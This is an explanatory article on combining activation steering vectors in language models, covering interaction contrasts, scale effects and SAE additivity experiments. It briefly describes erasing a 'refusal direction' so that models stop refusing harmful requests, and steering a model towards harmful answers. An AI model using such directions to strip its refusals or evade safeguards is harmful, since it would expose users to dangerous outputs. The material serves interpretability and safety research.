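# Predicting the joint effect of several steering vectors applied together

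## What does it mean to stack steering vectors?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it generates text, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, such as writing in French or refusing dangerous requests. The model needs no retraining and returns to normal as soon as the addition stops. Stacking means applying two or more vectors in the same forward pass, the single run of computation that produces the next bit of text. Most work on steering has used one vector at a time. Experiments with several have mainly used open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, with roughly 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It is mostly unknown whether their results carry over to larger commercial systems.

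### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result back to it. The activation at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting values and everything that earlier layers have added. This running total is called the residual stream.

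A layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network, the MLP, processes each token separately. With h for the activation at the start of the layer, and leaving out a rescaling step:

m = h + attention(h)

next h = m + MLP(m)

Anything added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, so many directions can coexist with little overlap. Adding a steering vector is the same operation that every layer performs. But attention and the MLP are not additive. Their response to two changes at once may not equal the sum of their responses to each, so the effect of stacking vectors has to be tested experimentally.

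### Making a steering vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued a new sentence. The unsteered model finished "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

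Any two prompts differ in accidental ways too, and later work averages the accidents out. The standard method is difference-in-means. Researchers have the model answer the same questions twice, once under instructions to show a trait (the behaviour or style they want to change) and once under instructions to avoid it. They average the activations over each set of answers and subtract:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

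*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) uses five pairs of opposed instructions and 20 questions for each trait, which makes 200 answers. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) also uses a second model to rate every answer, and discards those that don't show or avoid the trait as instructed. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) records activations only at the last position before the reply begins, instead of averaging over the whole answer.

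To steer, they then add the vector at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the trait.

That leaves two settings to choose, and neither has a default. Turner and colleagues got the best results from middle layers. Kang and colleagues found the same for brevity and for compliance with harmful requests, but steering the output language worked best at an early layer and barely worked at the latest layer they tried. Looking for the layer where the concept is easiest to detect doesn't help much either. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compares the best layers for steering and detection in three models that handle sound and images as well as text. The best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the best layer for detection ranged from 29% to the very end.

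Strengths are even harder to compare, because α has no natural unit. Raw steering vectors grow longer with depth and differ greatly in length between model families. Kang and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and still need strengths of 1 to 8 for Llama models and 10 to 80 for Qwen models. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) addresses this by expressing strength as a fraction of the activation's length, with values from 0.05 to 0.5. Without a conversion like this, a strength of 4 in one experiment may be roughly the same intervention as a strength of 40 in another.

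### SAE features and the refusal direction

Besides contrasting texts, researchers can find useful directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction in the set is called an SAE feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on the average token. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can steer with a feature's direction much as they do with a difference-in-means vector.

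The refusal direction is a difference of means, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in each of 13 open chat models. Adding it made the models refuse even a question about the health benefits of yoga, while erasing it largely stopped them refusing harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) showed that 11 kinds of refusal have distinct directions, although steering along any of them raises refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way.

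Steering vectors can be more or less distinct from one another. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (orthogonal, or at right angles) to 1 (identical). Joad and colleagues' refusal directions typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another.

### Ways to stack

The obvious way to combine two vectors at one layer is to add both:

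h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Each additional vector adds another term. Researchers also use several variants, which differ in how much of each vector they apply.

| Way of stacking | What enters the residual stream | Dose of each vector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ at one layer | Full |
| Different layers | α₁v₁ at one layer, α₂v₂ at another | Full |
| Orthogonalised sum | α₁v₁ + α₂u, where u is v₂ minus the part of it that lies along v₁ | Full for v₁, less for v₂ if the two overlap |
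| Tuned mean | (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂) / 2 | Half |
| Mean of unit vectors | α(v₁/‖v₁‖ + v₂/‖v₂‖) / 2, where ‖v‖ is the length of v | α/2 each |

When vectors are added at different layers, the earlier vector has already changed the model's computation by the time the later one is added, so the result is not just a sum spread across layers. Orthogonalising depends on order because the second vector loses the part it shares with the first. The labels can also be misleading. Subbiah and colleagues first find the best layer for each trait alone, and when two traits have different best layers, their orthogonalised sum and tuned mean both become the different-layers method, so all three labels refer to the same intervention.

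Averaging n unit steering vectors and scaling the mean by α applies each vector at a strength of only α/n. Subbiah and colleagues set α to about twice the typical length of a steering vector at the layer being steered, which comes to 30 for Qwen2.5-7B at layer 16. Each vector is then applied at strength 15 when there are two, which is roughly its natural length, and at 7.5 when there are four. A weak effect from four averaged vectors may therefore reflect the low strength of each vector rather than conflict between them. Coherence rose as they averaged more vectors, and they conclude that α probably has to increase with the number of vectors.

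A plain sum keeps every vector at full strength, but the total push grows with the number of vectors. If n vectors have length 1, are orthogonal and share one strength α, the combined push has length α√n under a plain sum and α/√n under a mean. Going from one vector to four doubles the push under a sum and halves it under a mean, so comparing the two methods fairly requires retuning the strength.

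All of these recipes use fixed strengths and no training. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) instead trains a context-dependent gate for each attribute, then trains the gates jointly for each combination.

### Scores, and the price of strength

Researchers usually check whether steering worked by having another language model grade the text. Izawa and colleagues and Subbiah and colleagues both use GPT-4.1-mini, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 on trait expression (how strongly the text shows the trait) and coherence (whether the text is clear and makes sense). The minimum coherence score is 50 in many experiments, but Subbiah and colleagues set it at 75 to exclude repetitive text.

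The trait judge has agreed well with human raters on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but that is weaker evidence that its scores are reliable for traits such as rhyme or the use of ampersands. Other groups use different scales. Kang and colleagues, for example, combine the outputs of a language detector and a safety classifier with reply length and a relevance rating in a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one component is low. Scores from different experiments are therefore rarely directly comparable.

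Increasing α tends to improve one mark and worsen the other. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derived the shape of this trade-off in a simplified model and checked it on eleven real ones. The chance that the target concept appears in the output mostly follows an S-curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, follows a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at α = 0. Near that point, the damage grows with the square of α, so doubling a small strength causes about four times as much damage. When α is very large, the prompt stops affecting the output, because the model rescales its activation to a standard size before choosing a token, and only v is left once αv is much larger than everything else. At a strength of 200, a joy vector put words such as "happiness" and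 "laughter" among the ten most likely next tokens.

The range of usable steering strengths can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steers Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful answers on 313 prompts by adding vectors at sixteen layers. At strength 1, every answer was coherent but only one was harmful. About 20% of the answers were coherent at strength 3, and about 1% at strength 5. Too much steering can also weaken the target trait. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), one over-steered configuration produced a long string of "just", "it" and "right", with coherence down 90 points and the trait score down almost 10.

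Standard benchmarks can miss this collapse. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by at most half a percent for five of their six traits, even at strengths where the written answers had become incoherent. Steering results therefore need both a trait score and a coherence score. For each vector, Subbiah and colleagues choose the setting with the highest trait score among those that keep average coherence at 75 or more. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the strength at which each method reaches the same coherence, then compares trait scores. However, tuning a vector this way leaves little room for a second one if the first already brings the model close to incoherence.

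### Why anyone stacks them

The practical reason to stack vectors, according to Kang and colleagues, is that a model in real use has to satisfy several demands at once. A company's assistant might need a safety vector to keep it refusing dangerous requests, a tone vector to keep it courteous and a language vector to keep it writing in Portuguese. Different people may have made the three at different times, and it would be convenient to simply switch them all on. *EasySteer* (2025), a framework for running steered models, already encourages this by including a library of ready-made vectors for safety, language, sentiment and personality.

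Adding steering vectors takes very little extra computation. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, estimates that one vector adds about 0.02% to the working memory of a typical 7-billion-parameter model at a context of about 4,000 tokens, and a far smaller percentage to its computation. But Wu also points out that prompting the model for the same behavior adds nearly as little, and that prompting outperformed steering on AxBench, a benchmark that compares the two. The case for vectors rests more on robustness. Users can override a prompt with a jailbreak, a message designed to get around a model's safeguards, and models can drift away from their instructions over a long conversation, whereas a vector is applied again at every token.

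When two steering vectors are applied together, their effects may simply add up. But one vector may also strengthen, weaken or distort the effect of the other, or the pair may produce behaviour that neither produces alone.

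## How would additive, interacting and emergent effects differ?

To tell these outcomes apart, an experimenter has to run the same prompts with neither vector, with A alone, with B alone, and with both. Medical researchers use the same design to test two drugs in one trial.

Let h be the activation at the steered layer, and let a and b be the two steering vectors, each already multiplied by its strength. Let f(x) be the behaviour measure, such as the probability of a refusal or a trait-expression score, when the rest of the model runs from activation x. The four conditions give f(h), f(h + a), f(h + b) and f(h + a + b).

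If the two effects add, the joint result should be

f(h + a) + f(h + b) − f(h)

The baseline comes off once because both single-vector results include it. The interaction is the gap between the real joint result and this prediction:

I = f(h + a + b) − f(h + a) − f(h + b) + f(h)

Epidemiologists call this the interaction contrast. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* applies the term to pairs of risk factors for disease, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses the same formula for response rates to two treatments.

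Suppose a model's warmth score is 20 without steering, 35 with vector A and 30 with vector B. If the effects are additive, the score with both vectors will be 45, because A adds 15 and B adds 10. A joint score of 60 would mean an interaction of +15, so the vectors reinforce each other. A joint score of 38 would mean an interaction of −7, so the vectors interfere with each other, even though the score is higher than with either vector alone.

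### Where the interaction comes from

For small vectors, a Taylor expansion shows what determines I. It approximates f near h using its slopes and its curvature. Let g be the list of slopes, one for each number in the activation, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as the activation moves. A prime marks a column of numbers turned into a row, so that g′a is a single number. Then

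f(h + a) ≈ f(h) + g′a + ½a′Ha

f(h + b) ≈ f(h) + g′b + ½b′Hb

f(h + a + b) ≈ f(h) + g′a + g′b + ½a′Ha + ½b′Hb + a′Hb

In the interaction contrast, everything cancels except the last term:

I ≈ a′Hb

This term measures how much adding B changes the model's sensitivity to A, or vice versa. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) describe interaction the same way for any outcome that depends on two continuous quantities. In a second-order approximation, the product of the two quantities represents their interaction, while each squared term involves only one quantity.

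The interaction grows faster with strength than the separate effects do. Doubling both vectors roughly doubles what each does alone, as long as the slopes dominate, but it quadruples the interaction term, a′Hb. A pair that looks additive at low strength can therefore interact noticeably at a higher one. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, found a similar pattern when they removed SAE features from a model's activations. In eight of nine settings, halving the amount they removed lowered their SAE Additivity Residual, the share of behavioural variation that single-feature effects leave unexplained.

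The interaction is zero at any strength if f is affine over the activations in the experiment, meaning that it is a constant plus a weighted sum, f(h) = c + w′h. The constants and the terms w′h, w′a and w′b all cancel in the contrast. Ma and colleagues prove the general version of this for any number of features. Attention and the MLP are not affine, so the realistic question about a transformer is how large the interaction is.

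Orthogonal vectors can still interact, because orthogonality means that a′b = 0, while the interaction depends on a′Hb. For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers and the behaviour measure is their product. Starting from (0, 0), adding either of the orthogonal vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) alone leaves the measure at 0. Adding both raises it to 1, so the whole joint effect is interaction.

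Orthogonality would remove the leading term for every pair only if H were a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that f curves equally in all directions. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated this kind of matrix for four behaviours at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour by the model's loss on one chosen first word, such as the "I" that opens many refusals. The largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. They steered with one vector at a time, so these results don't show that any particular orthogonal pair interacts, but they do remove the general reason to expect that orthogonal pairs won't.

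H also depends on h, and therefore on the prompt. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, showed this kind of dependence for task vectors, which are changes to a model's weights rather than its activations. Combining code and safety training produced about 6 percentage points more interaction than combining code and maths training on coding prompts, but only 0.1 points more on maths prompts. Averaging over mixed prompts can hide such differences, or cancel a positive interaction on some prompts against a negative one on others.

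### The same mechanism on different scales

Azizi and colleagues split the curvature into a part from the non-linear layers after the point of steering and a part from softmax. Softmax converts logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token, into probabilities. Its part of the curvature would remain even if all the later layers were linear, so some of the interaction depends on measuring behaviour in probabilities.

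An alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the behaviour. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, negative below that, and have no upper or lower limit. Some evidence suggests that steering works additively on this scale. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They varied the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt, up to 128. A formula that adds one log-odds term for steering and another for the examples predicted the model's answers on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

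Bigelow and colleagues combined a vector with examples rather than a second vector, and they studied only yes-or-no concepts. The relationship they found also broke down at large steering strengths. Still, their result makes log-odds a sensible scale to try first when looking for additivity.

Suppose each of two vectors adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a behaviour, and together they add 3. There is no interaction on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, whether the effects look additive depends on the baseline.

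| Neither vector | One vector | Both vectors | Prediction if probabilities added | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 69% | 56% | Reinforcement |
| 18% | 50% | 82% | 82% | Additivity |
| 50% | 82% | 95% | 114% | Interference |

The mechanism is the same in every row. From a baseline of 10%, the first vector moves the model onto the steep part of the S-curve, where the second has more effect. From 50%, the first vector covers most of the distance to 100%, so the second can add little, and the prediction of 114% is impossible. An experimenter would therefore report that the vectors reinforce each other if all the test prompts had a low baseline, or that they interfere with each other if all the baselines were near 50%.

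Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists about this problem with response probabilities. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes it disappear. In one study they discuss, smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos exposure multiplied it by 10.2, and the two together multiplied it by 43.1. If the increases in risk added, the joint figure would be 30.9, and if the risks multiplied, it would be 221. The data are statistically compatible with adding but fall far short of multiplying, so they can be read as showing no interaction on an additive scale or a strong negative one on a multiplicative scale.

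Changing the scale can't remove every kind of interaction at once. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. A claim that two vectors "don't interact" is therefore incomplete unless the scale is specified.

This also matters in practice. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) examined 188 statistically significant interactions between people's sex and genetic scores in a large British health database. Raising the outcome to a power or taking its logarithm made 46% of them lose significance.

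The choice of scale depends on the question, as Rohrer and Arslan (2021) argue for psychology. Someone deploying a steered model may care most about how many harmful replies reach users, which calls for probabilities, while a researcher studying how the model combines two vectors has more reason to use log-odds. Reporting the results of all four conditions lets readers calculate the effects on either scale.

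Some interactions remain under every rescaling that preserves the order of scores. If A raises a trait when used alone but lowers it when B is also present, no such rescaling can make their effects additive. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, therefore treat only interactions without such a crossover as removable.

With steering, however, even a reversal may reflect too much total steering, without any conflict between what the two vectors represent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that as strength increases, the probability of most words related to the target concept rises and then falls. Adding the same vector twice could therefore push the probability of such a word past its peak.

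*PRISM* (2026) found a similar ambiguity when it tested pairs of instructions that told a language-model judge to put more or less weight on two properties of a text, in all four combinations. Across 15 pairs, the interactions were typically about a third as large as the instructions' separate effects. But the experiment could not establish whether one instruction changed the weight the judge gave to the other property, or whether the final score simply responded nonlinearly to the weights. Experiments that stack steering vectors have the same problem when they rely on a single score.

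### Scores with a ceiling and a floor

Trait-expression scores from 0 to 100 have a cruder form of this problem. If one vector raises a score from 20 to 70 and another raises it from 20 to 80, additivity predicts 130. The judge can give at most 100, so the measured interaction will be −30 or lower however well the vectors combine. Stronger vectors are more likely to reach this ceiling, so they will seem to interfere with each other more.

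The floor has the opposite effect. Two vectors may each make a reply slightly less cold without lifting it above a score of 0. Together they may raise the score to 30, which looks like strong reinforcement.

Rohrer and Arslan show with simulated data that a ceiling, or a rating scale with a few ordered levels, can make an interaction appear when the underlying quantities don't interact. They recommend statistical models that match the scale. A censored model treats a score of 100 as "100 or more". An ordinal model assumes that higher ratings mean more of the trait, but not that the steps between ratings are equal. Neither model can recover much if nearly every reply scores 100, so it is better to pick steering strengths at which the additive prediction stays well inside the scale.

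When a behaviour is a choice between fixed answers, experimenters can measure it without the judge. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures steering by the change in a logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't. Logit differences have no ceiling, and for a choice between two answers they equal the log-odds.

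### Adding vectors multiplies probabilities

The log-odds example treats a behaviour as an event that either happens or doesn't. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, but the same reasoning applies to all of them at once.

Suppose the steering happens just before a linear output layer, which multiplies the activation by a matrix W to produce one logit per token. With both vectors, the logits are

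W(h + a + b) = Wh + Wa + Wb

Softmax raises the number e to the power of each logit and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Because adding exponents multiplies the powers, the contributions of the two vectors multiply. Let p₀, p_A and p_B be a token's probability with neither vector, with A and with B. Then, before rescaling, its probability with both is proportional to

p₀ × (p_A / p₀) × (p_B / p₀) = p_A × p_B / p₀

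Each vector re-weights the possible next tokens, and the sum of the vectors applies both re-weightings. Zhu and colleagues define additivity for task vectors this way, and measure interaction by how far the merged model's probabilities depart from it.

In an invented example with four possible next words, vector A makes words about the sea four times as likely relative to the others, and vector B does the same for words about the cold.

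| Word | Neither | A (sea) | B (cold) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wave | 30% | 55% | 14% | 28% |
| frost | 30% | 14% | 55% | 28% |
| iceberg | 10% | 18% | 18% | 37% |
| chair | 30% | 14% | 14% | 7% |

"Iceberg" is far from the most likely word with either vector alone, but becomes the most likely with both, because it is the only word that gains from both re-weightings. If the model instead used A half the time and B half the time, "iceberg" would stay at 18%. Adding vectors can thus make outputs that fit both concepts more likely, whereas alternating between them would mostly produce outputs that fit one.

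The formula is exact only in this simplified setting, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues also used to derive their theory. In a real transformer, the model rescales the activation before the output layer, and vectors added earlier also pass through further attention and MLP steps. Either can stop the vectors' effects from multiplying as the formula predicts. The formula also covers one token at a time, and once steering has changed the first few words of a reply, the model is continuing a different text.

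### A test for emergence

Each vector alone raised the word "iceberg" from 10% to 18%, and multiplying those two changes fully explains the joint result, so the rise isn't an emergent intersection, even though it looks new. Showing emergence requires a third measure, of behaviour typical of the combined concept, that neither vector changes alone.

Imagine one vector for anger and one for legal language. The first two measures score how angry and how legalistic a reply is. The third, f_C, is the share of replies that threaten to sue. An emergent intersection would have this pattern:

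f_C(h + a) ≈ f_C(h)

f_C(h + b) ≈ f_C(h)

f_C(h + a + b) well above f_C(h)

In that case, the interaction contrast for the third measure equals almost the whole joint effect. Emergence is therefore a special case of interaction, and it can occur even if the anger and legal-language scores add perfectly. Psychologists look for a similar pattern when they ask people which properties belong to a combined concept but to neither of its parts.

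A combination can lie further from the baseline than either part even when the effects only add, so greater distance is not enough to show that they interact. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) explain why in *LLM GerryMandering*, a study of how language models treat people with several minority identities. Suppose that one identity raises a model's rating of a person's anxiety by 3 points, and another raises its rating of their depression by 4. If these changes simply add, someone with both identities lies 5 points from the reference person, further than someone with either identity alone, because the changes are at right angles and √(3² + 4²) = 5.

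Rahul and colleagues created 150 datasets without any interactions and tested 738 pairs of identities in each. A rule that infers an interaction whenever the combined effect exceeds each separate effect wrongly flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset. It can also miss real interactions when the two separate effects point in opposite directions. The researchers instead calculate the additive prediction for every measure and take the distance between that prediction and the observed result. An experiment that scores steered text on several traits could use the same method.

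The hardest condition to establish is that neither vector alone changes the third measure. Suppose threats to sue start at a log-odds of −8 and each vector adds 4. The probability of a threat is then 0.03% with neither vector, 1.8% with either one and 50% with both. In 50 replies per setup, an experimenter would expect about one threat from each vector alone and 25 from the pair. This would look like a clear case of emergence, even though the effects on the log-odds were additive. Taimeskhanov and colleagues make a related point about single vectors, which can substantially change a concept's probability while words for that concept remain too rare to appear in sampled text.

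A convincing test therefore needs either many more replies from the single-vector conditions or a measure that can detect changes in rare behaviour, such as the log-odds of a fixed phrase. Researchers also have to name the third measure in advance, because anyone who scores steered text on hundreds of traits and then looks for surprises will find a few by chance.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts a vector for a combined concept directly, then tests whether any combination of the two single-concept vectors can account for it. If none can, adding the single-concept vectors may not reach the combined concept at all. That result would concern where the model represents the concept and would not establish how the model behaves when the sum is applied.

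### Controls

Any large addition to the residual stream can disturb a model, whatever its direction. If adding B weakens A's trait, B may conflict with A, or the extra push may have damaged the text. The experimenter can separate these explanations by combining A with random vectors of the same length as B. If the random vectors weaken A's trait just as much, the size of the addition is enough to explain the loss.

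*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of control for single vectors, comparing a steering direction with a random one and two others, all at matched magnitude. Azizi and colleagues found that models are far more sensitive in some directions than in others, so vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. Coherence scores for every condition help show whether the random vectors were a fair match.

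Each vector must have the same strength alone as it has in the pair. For example, if the joint condition averages the two vectors, the single-vector runs must also use half strength.

The two vectors should also be comparable with each other. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that vector lengths differ considerably between traits and layers, so the longer vector can dominate a sum. Scaling both to the same length solves only part of the problem. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found almost no relationship between the size of the activation difference behind a vector and how well the vector worked (R² = 0.002), so it is safer to match the vectors by their measured effects on their own traits as well. A small vector may also look additive only because it keeps the model close to the original, which is why Zhu and colleagues equalised the lengths of their task vectors.

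Every condition also needs scores for traits that its vectors don't target. A formality vector may lower humour, for example. If nobody measures humour under that vector alone, a drop in humour when it is combined with a humour vector will look like a clash between the two. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that steering can affect other concepts when the model's representations of them overlap with the target. A test for emergence uses one of these untargeted traits as its third measure.

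Finally, detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a single vector's effect. The interaction estimate combines four averages, each with its own random error, while the estimate of one vector's effect combines two. If replies are independent and equally variable, an interaction half as large as a single vector's effect needs about eight times as many replies per condition for the same statistical confidence. Using the same prompts in all four conditions reduces that number because differences between prompts largely cancel.

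## How well do single-feature effects predict joint effects?

Testing every combination of two steering vectors takes four conditions, but 16 vectors have 65,536 combinations, which is too many to test. It would therefore help if the vectors' individual effects could predict their joint effects. Ma and colleagues have measured this most directly, mostly by removing SAE features from a model's activations and, in one experiment, by adding steering directions. Individual effects predicted the joint effect of removing features well, but they explained less than half of the variation in the joint effect of adding directions.

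### Removing features in subsets

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues choose one layer and one token position and find the 16 SAE features that are most active there. Each feature contributes its activation level times its direction, δᵢ = zᵢdᵢ, to the activation h. The researchers pick a subset S of the 16 to keep and subtract the others:

h(S) = h − (sum of δᵢ over the features not in S)

Everything else in the activation stays fixed, including the weaker features and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives back the original activation exactly. The rest of the model then runs from h(S), and g(S) is one number measured from the result, such as the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb.

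After doing this for many subsets, they fit two simple formulas to the responses. The first-order model is a constant plus one effect for each feature kept:

g(S) ≈ c + (sum of θᵢ over the features in S)

The pairwise model adds a term θᵢⱼ for every pair of features kept together. With 16 features, the first-order model has 17 coefficients and the pairwise model has 137.

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variance in g that the best such formula misses:

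SAR₁ = mean squared error of the best first-order model / variance of g across subsets

A value of 0 means that single effects fully explain the joint effects, and a value of 1 means that they predict no better than always guessing the average. SAR₂ is the same quantity for the pairwise model.

Here is the calculation for two features with invented responses:

| Features kept | Response | Best first-order model | Error |
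|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Keeping A raises the response by 2 if B is absent and by 4 if B is present, so its average effect is 3. B's average effect is 2. A constant of −0.5 makes the average prediction match the average response, which is 2. Every squared error is 0.25, and the variance of the responses is (4 + 0 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 3.5. SAR₁ is therefore 0.25 / 3.5, or about 0.07.

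Although the residual is only 7%, adding the separately measured effects of A and B predicts 2 + 1 = 3 for the pair, when the real response is 5. The first-order model does better because the researchers fit it to joint responses too, so its effect for A is an average over cases with and without B. A low SAR₁ means that some list of single effects predicts the combinations well, but effects measured one at a time may not.

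Even when the whole joint effect is interaction, with responses of 0, 0, 0 and 1, SAR₁ is only one third.

### What the residual guarantees

Ma and colleagues prove that this residual consists entirely of interactions. If a coin flip decides independently whether to keep each feature, then

SAR_r = (1/V) × sum over groups B of more than r features of (1/4)^|B| × (average Δ_B)²

V is the variance of g, |B| is the number of features in the group, and Δ_B is the group's interaction. For a pair, this is the interaction contrast. For three features, it is the change in two features' contrast when the third is present, and so on for larger groups. The average is over all the ways of keeping or removing the remaining features. In the worked example, the only group is the pair, with a contrast of 2, so the formula gives (1/16) × 2² / 3.5, which is again 0.07.

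The formula averages a pair's interaction across contexts before squaring it, so two features can interact strongly and still contribute nothing as a pair if they reinforce each other in some contexts and interfere equally in others. The formula then counts their effect as an interaction among three or more features, which a pairwise model can't capture.

Someone choosing among combinations may care less about exact responses than about which combination works best. A second theorem covers this case. Let S and T be two random subsets, and let a be the best model of order r. Then

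average of (g(S) − g(T))², counting only pairs that a misorders or ties / 2V ≤ SAR_r

If a model ranks two subsets in the wrong order, its error in predicting the difference between them must be at least as large as the real difference. Serious ranking errors therefore require large prediction errors, which SAR_r limits. Prediction errors don't always change the ranking, though. The first-order model in the worked example has a residual of 0.07 but ranks all four subsets correctly.

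### Results for removal

The main experiments used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, with six behaviours that each depend on the model's next token. For every prompt, Ma and colleagues tested 384 random subsets, using 256 to fit the models and the other 128 to test them. The reported residuals therefore include some error from fitting with limited data. As a check, they replaced the behaviour with a linear function of the activation, and the residual fell to zero within numerical precision.

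These are the median values of SAR₁ over 1,000 prompts:

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Identifying an indirect object | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Greater-than comparison | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

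For a typical prompt, single effects explain roughly 92% to 98% of the variance. They also rank the combinations well. Rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and real order of the test subsets, averaged 0.9782 for the first-order model and 0.9959 for the pairwise model. The pairwise model scored higher in all 18 settings.

That gain looks small because the first-order ranking was already close to perfect, but pairwise terms help more with some practical questions. Averaged over the 18 settings, the first-order model mispredicted whether a removal would raise or lower the behaviour about 9% of the time, compared with about 5% for the pairwise model. The subset that the first-order model ranked highest fell short of the best test subset by an average of 2.7% of the available range, compared with 0.5% for the pairwise model.

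Extra coefficients alone don't explain the improvement. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms, the model ranked subsets less accurately in every setting. But pair terms don't always recover most of what single effects miss. For greater-than comparisons in Gemma, they recovered only 28%.

### Choice of direction and depth

These results depend on which directions the researchers remove. To test this, Ma and colleagues split the sum of the same 16 contributions into 16 new pieces, each a mixture of the originals. If the original contributions are the columns of a matrix D, the new pieces are the columns of DQ, where Q is a random rotation that leaves the sum of the columns unchanged. The new pieces span the same space as the originals and pass through the same later layers.

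SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated pieces in all 18 comparisons. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.0218 for SAE features and 0.1196 for the rotated pieces. For greater-than comparisons in the same model, the medians were nearly equal, at 0.0646 and 0.0656. Difference-in-means vectors may well mix several SAE features, so they might also combine less additively, but this experiment didn't include them.

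Across six SAEs trained for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, SAR₁ tracked how often the first-order model predicted the wrong direction for an effect, but reconstruction error did not. An SAE with lower reconstruction error therefore isn't necessarily more additive.

Depth also matters. Ma and colleagues compared early and late layers for three behaviours in each of three models, and SAR₁ was lower at the late layer in eight of the nine cases. For copying in Mistral, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. Rotated pieces also showed this fall in eight of nine cases, so part of the reason is probably that less non-linear computation remains after a late layer. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* describes earlier work in which changes at an early layer produced step-like changes at the final layer. When the response is step-like, two small changes can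 have a large effect together even if each has almost none alone.

However, the very last layers weren't always the most additive. For greater-than comparisons in Llama, SAR₁ was 0.323 at layer 8, 0.130 at layer 16, 0.056 at layer 21 and 0.215 at layer 27. In Gemma, it was lowest at layer 22. The main results come from layer 21 in Llama and layer 22 in Gemma, where the models were most additive, at least for this behaviour.

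### Adding directions

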